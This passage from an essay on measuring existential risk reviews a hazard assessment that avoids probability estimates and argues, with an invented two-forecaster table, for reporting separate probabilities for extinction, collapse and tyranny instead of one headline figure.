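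They therefore assess four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. An event that killed relatively few people but halted civil society could still count as a catastrophe. They also distinguish catastrophe from the collapse of civilisation and from extinction, and ask whether humanity would recover from each. They have high confidence that extinction is permanent and medium confidence in what is known about recovery from catastrophes, but low confidence about how a catastrophe might lead to collapse or extinction.

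Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities, even though the Act asks for them. They argue that the evidence is sparse and that the six hazards are too different for comparing their probabilities to be informative. They put the chance of a supereruption at about one in 15,000 a year, or about 0.5% over eighty years, but this is the chance of an eruption, not of extinction. For nuclear war this century, the estimates they found ranged from negligible to over 80%. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain.

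Their caution avoids false precision, but it makes the assessment less useful for deciding how to divide money between AI safety and volcano monitoring. Officials who make that decision will rely on some view of the probabilities, even if nobody writes it down, so a wide range with an explanation would help them more than no figure.

### One figure or several

A single estimate of existential risk can hide large disagreements. In the invented example below, two forecasters use the same definition and both report 10%. The outcomes are mutually exclusive, and the smaller lasting loss removes 20% of the future's value.

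| Outcome by 2106 | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 8% | 1% |
| Permanent collapse | 1% | 2% |
| Permanent tyranny | 1% | 7% |
| **Existential risk** | **10%** | **10%** |
| A smaller lasting loss | 5% | 40% |

A would probably spend most on preventing extinction, and B on preventing tyranny. They also disagree about how good the future will be. If a future with none of these outcomes is worth 100 and one with an existential catastrophe is worth 0, A's expected value is 89 and B's is 82. The difference comes entirely from smaller losses that their estimates of existential risk leave out.

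Separate figures would show all this and would partly answer both objections to the threshold. Readers who share MacAskill and Assadi's concern could include the smaller losses, and those who agree with Cremer and Kemp could look at extinction alone. A reader who thinks a permanent tyranny would keep 60% of the future's value, and who sets the threshold at 50%, could leave tyranny out and get 9% for A and 3% for B. None of these readers could make their adjustments from the headline figure of 10% alone.

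Estimating expected value directly, as Arepo proposes, would avoid the threshold but make disagreement about values a bigger problem. A forecaster would have to put a number on how much worse a tyranny is than a free society. If forecasters instead gave a separate probability for each outcome, readers could make that judgment themselves.

Separate figures have drawbacks too. Forecasters have to define several outcomes instead of one and make sure they don't overlap. Their answers may fail to add up, as happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk. A list can leave out disasters nobody has thought of, whereas a broad definition of existential catastrophe includes anything bad enough. Adding a category for other losses of comparable size would fix this, but it would bring back the value judgement the list was meant to avoid.

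A single figure is also easier to remember, to compare from year to year and to use when deciding total spending. If a newspaper had room for only one row of the table, readers would find extinction the easiest to understand. But they would see 8% for A and 1% for B and naturally conclude that A was more pessimistic, although B expects the worse future.
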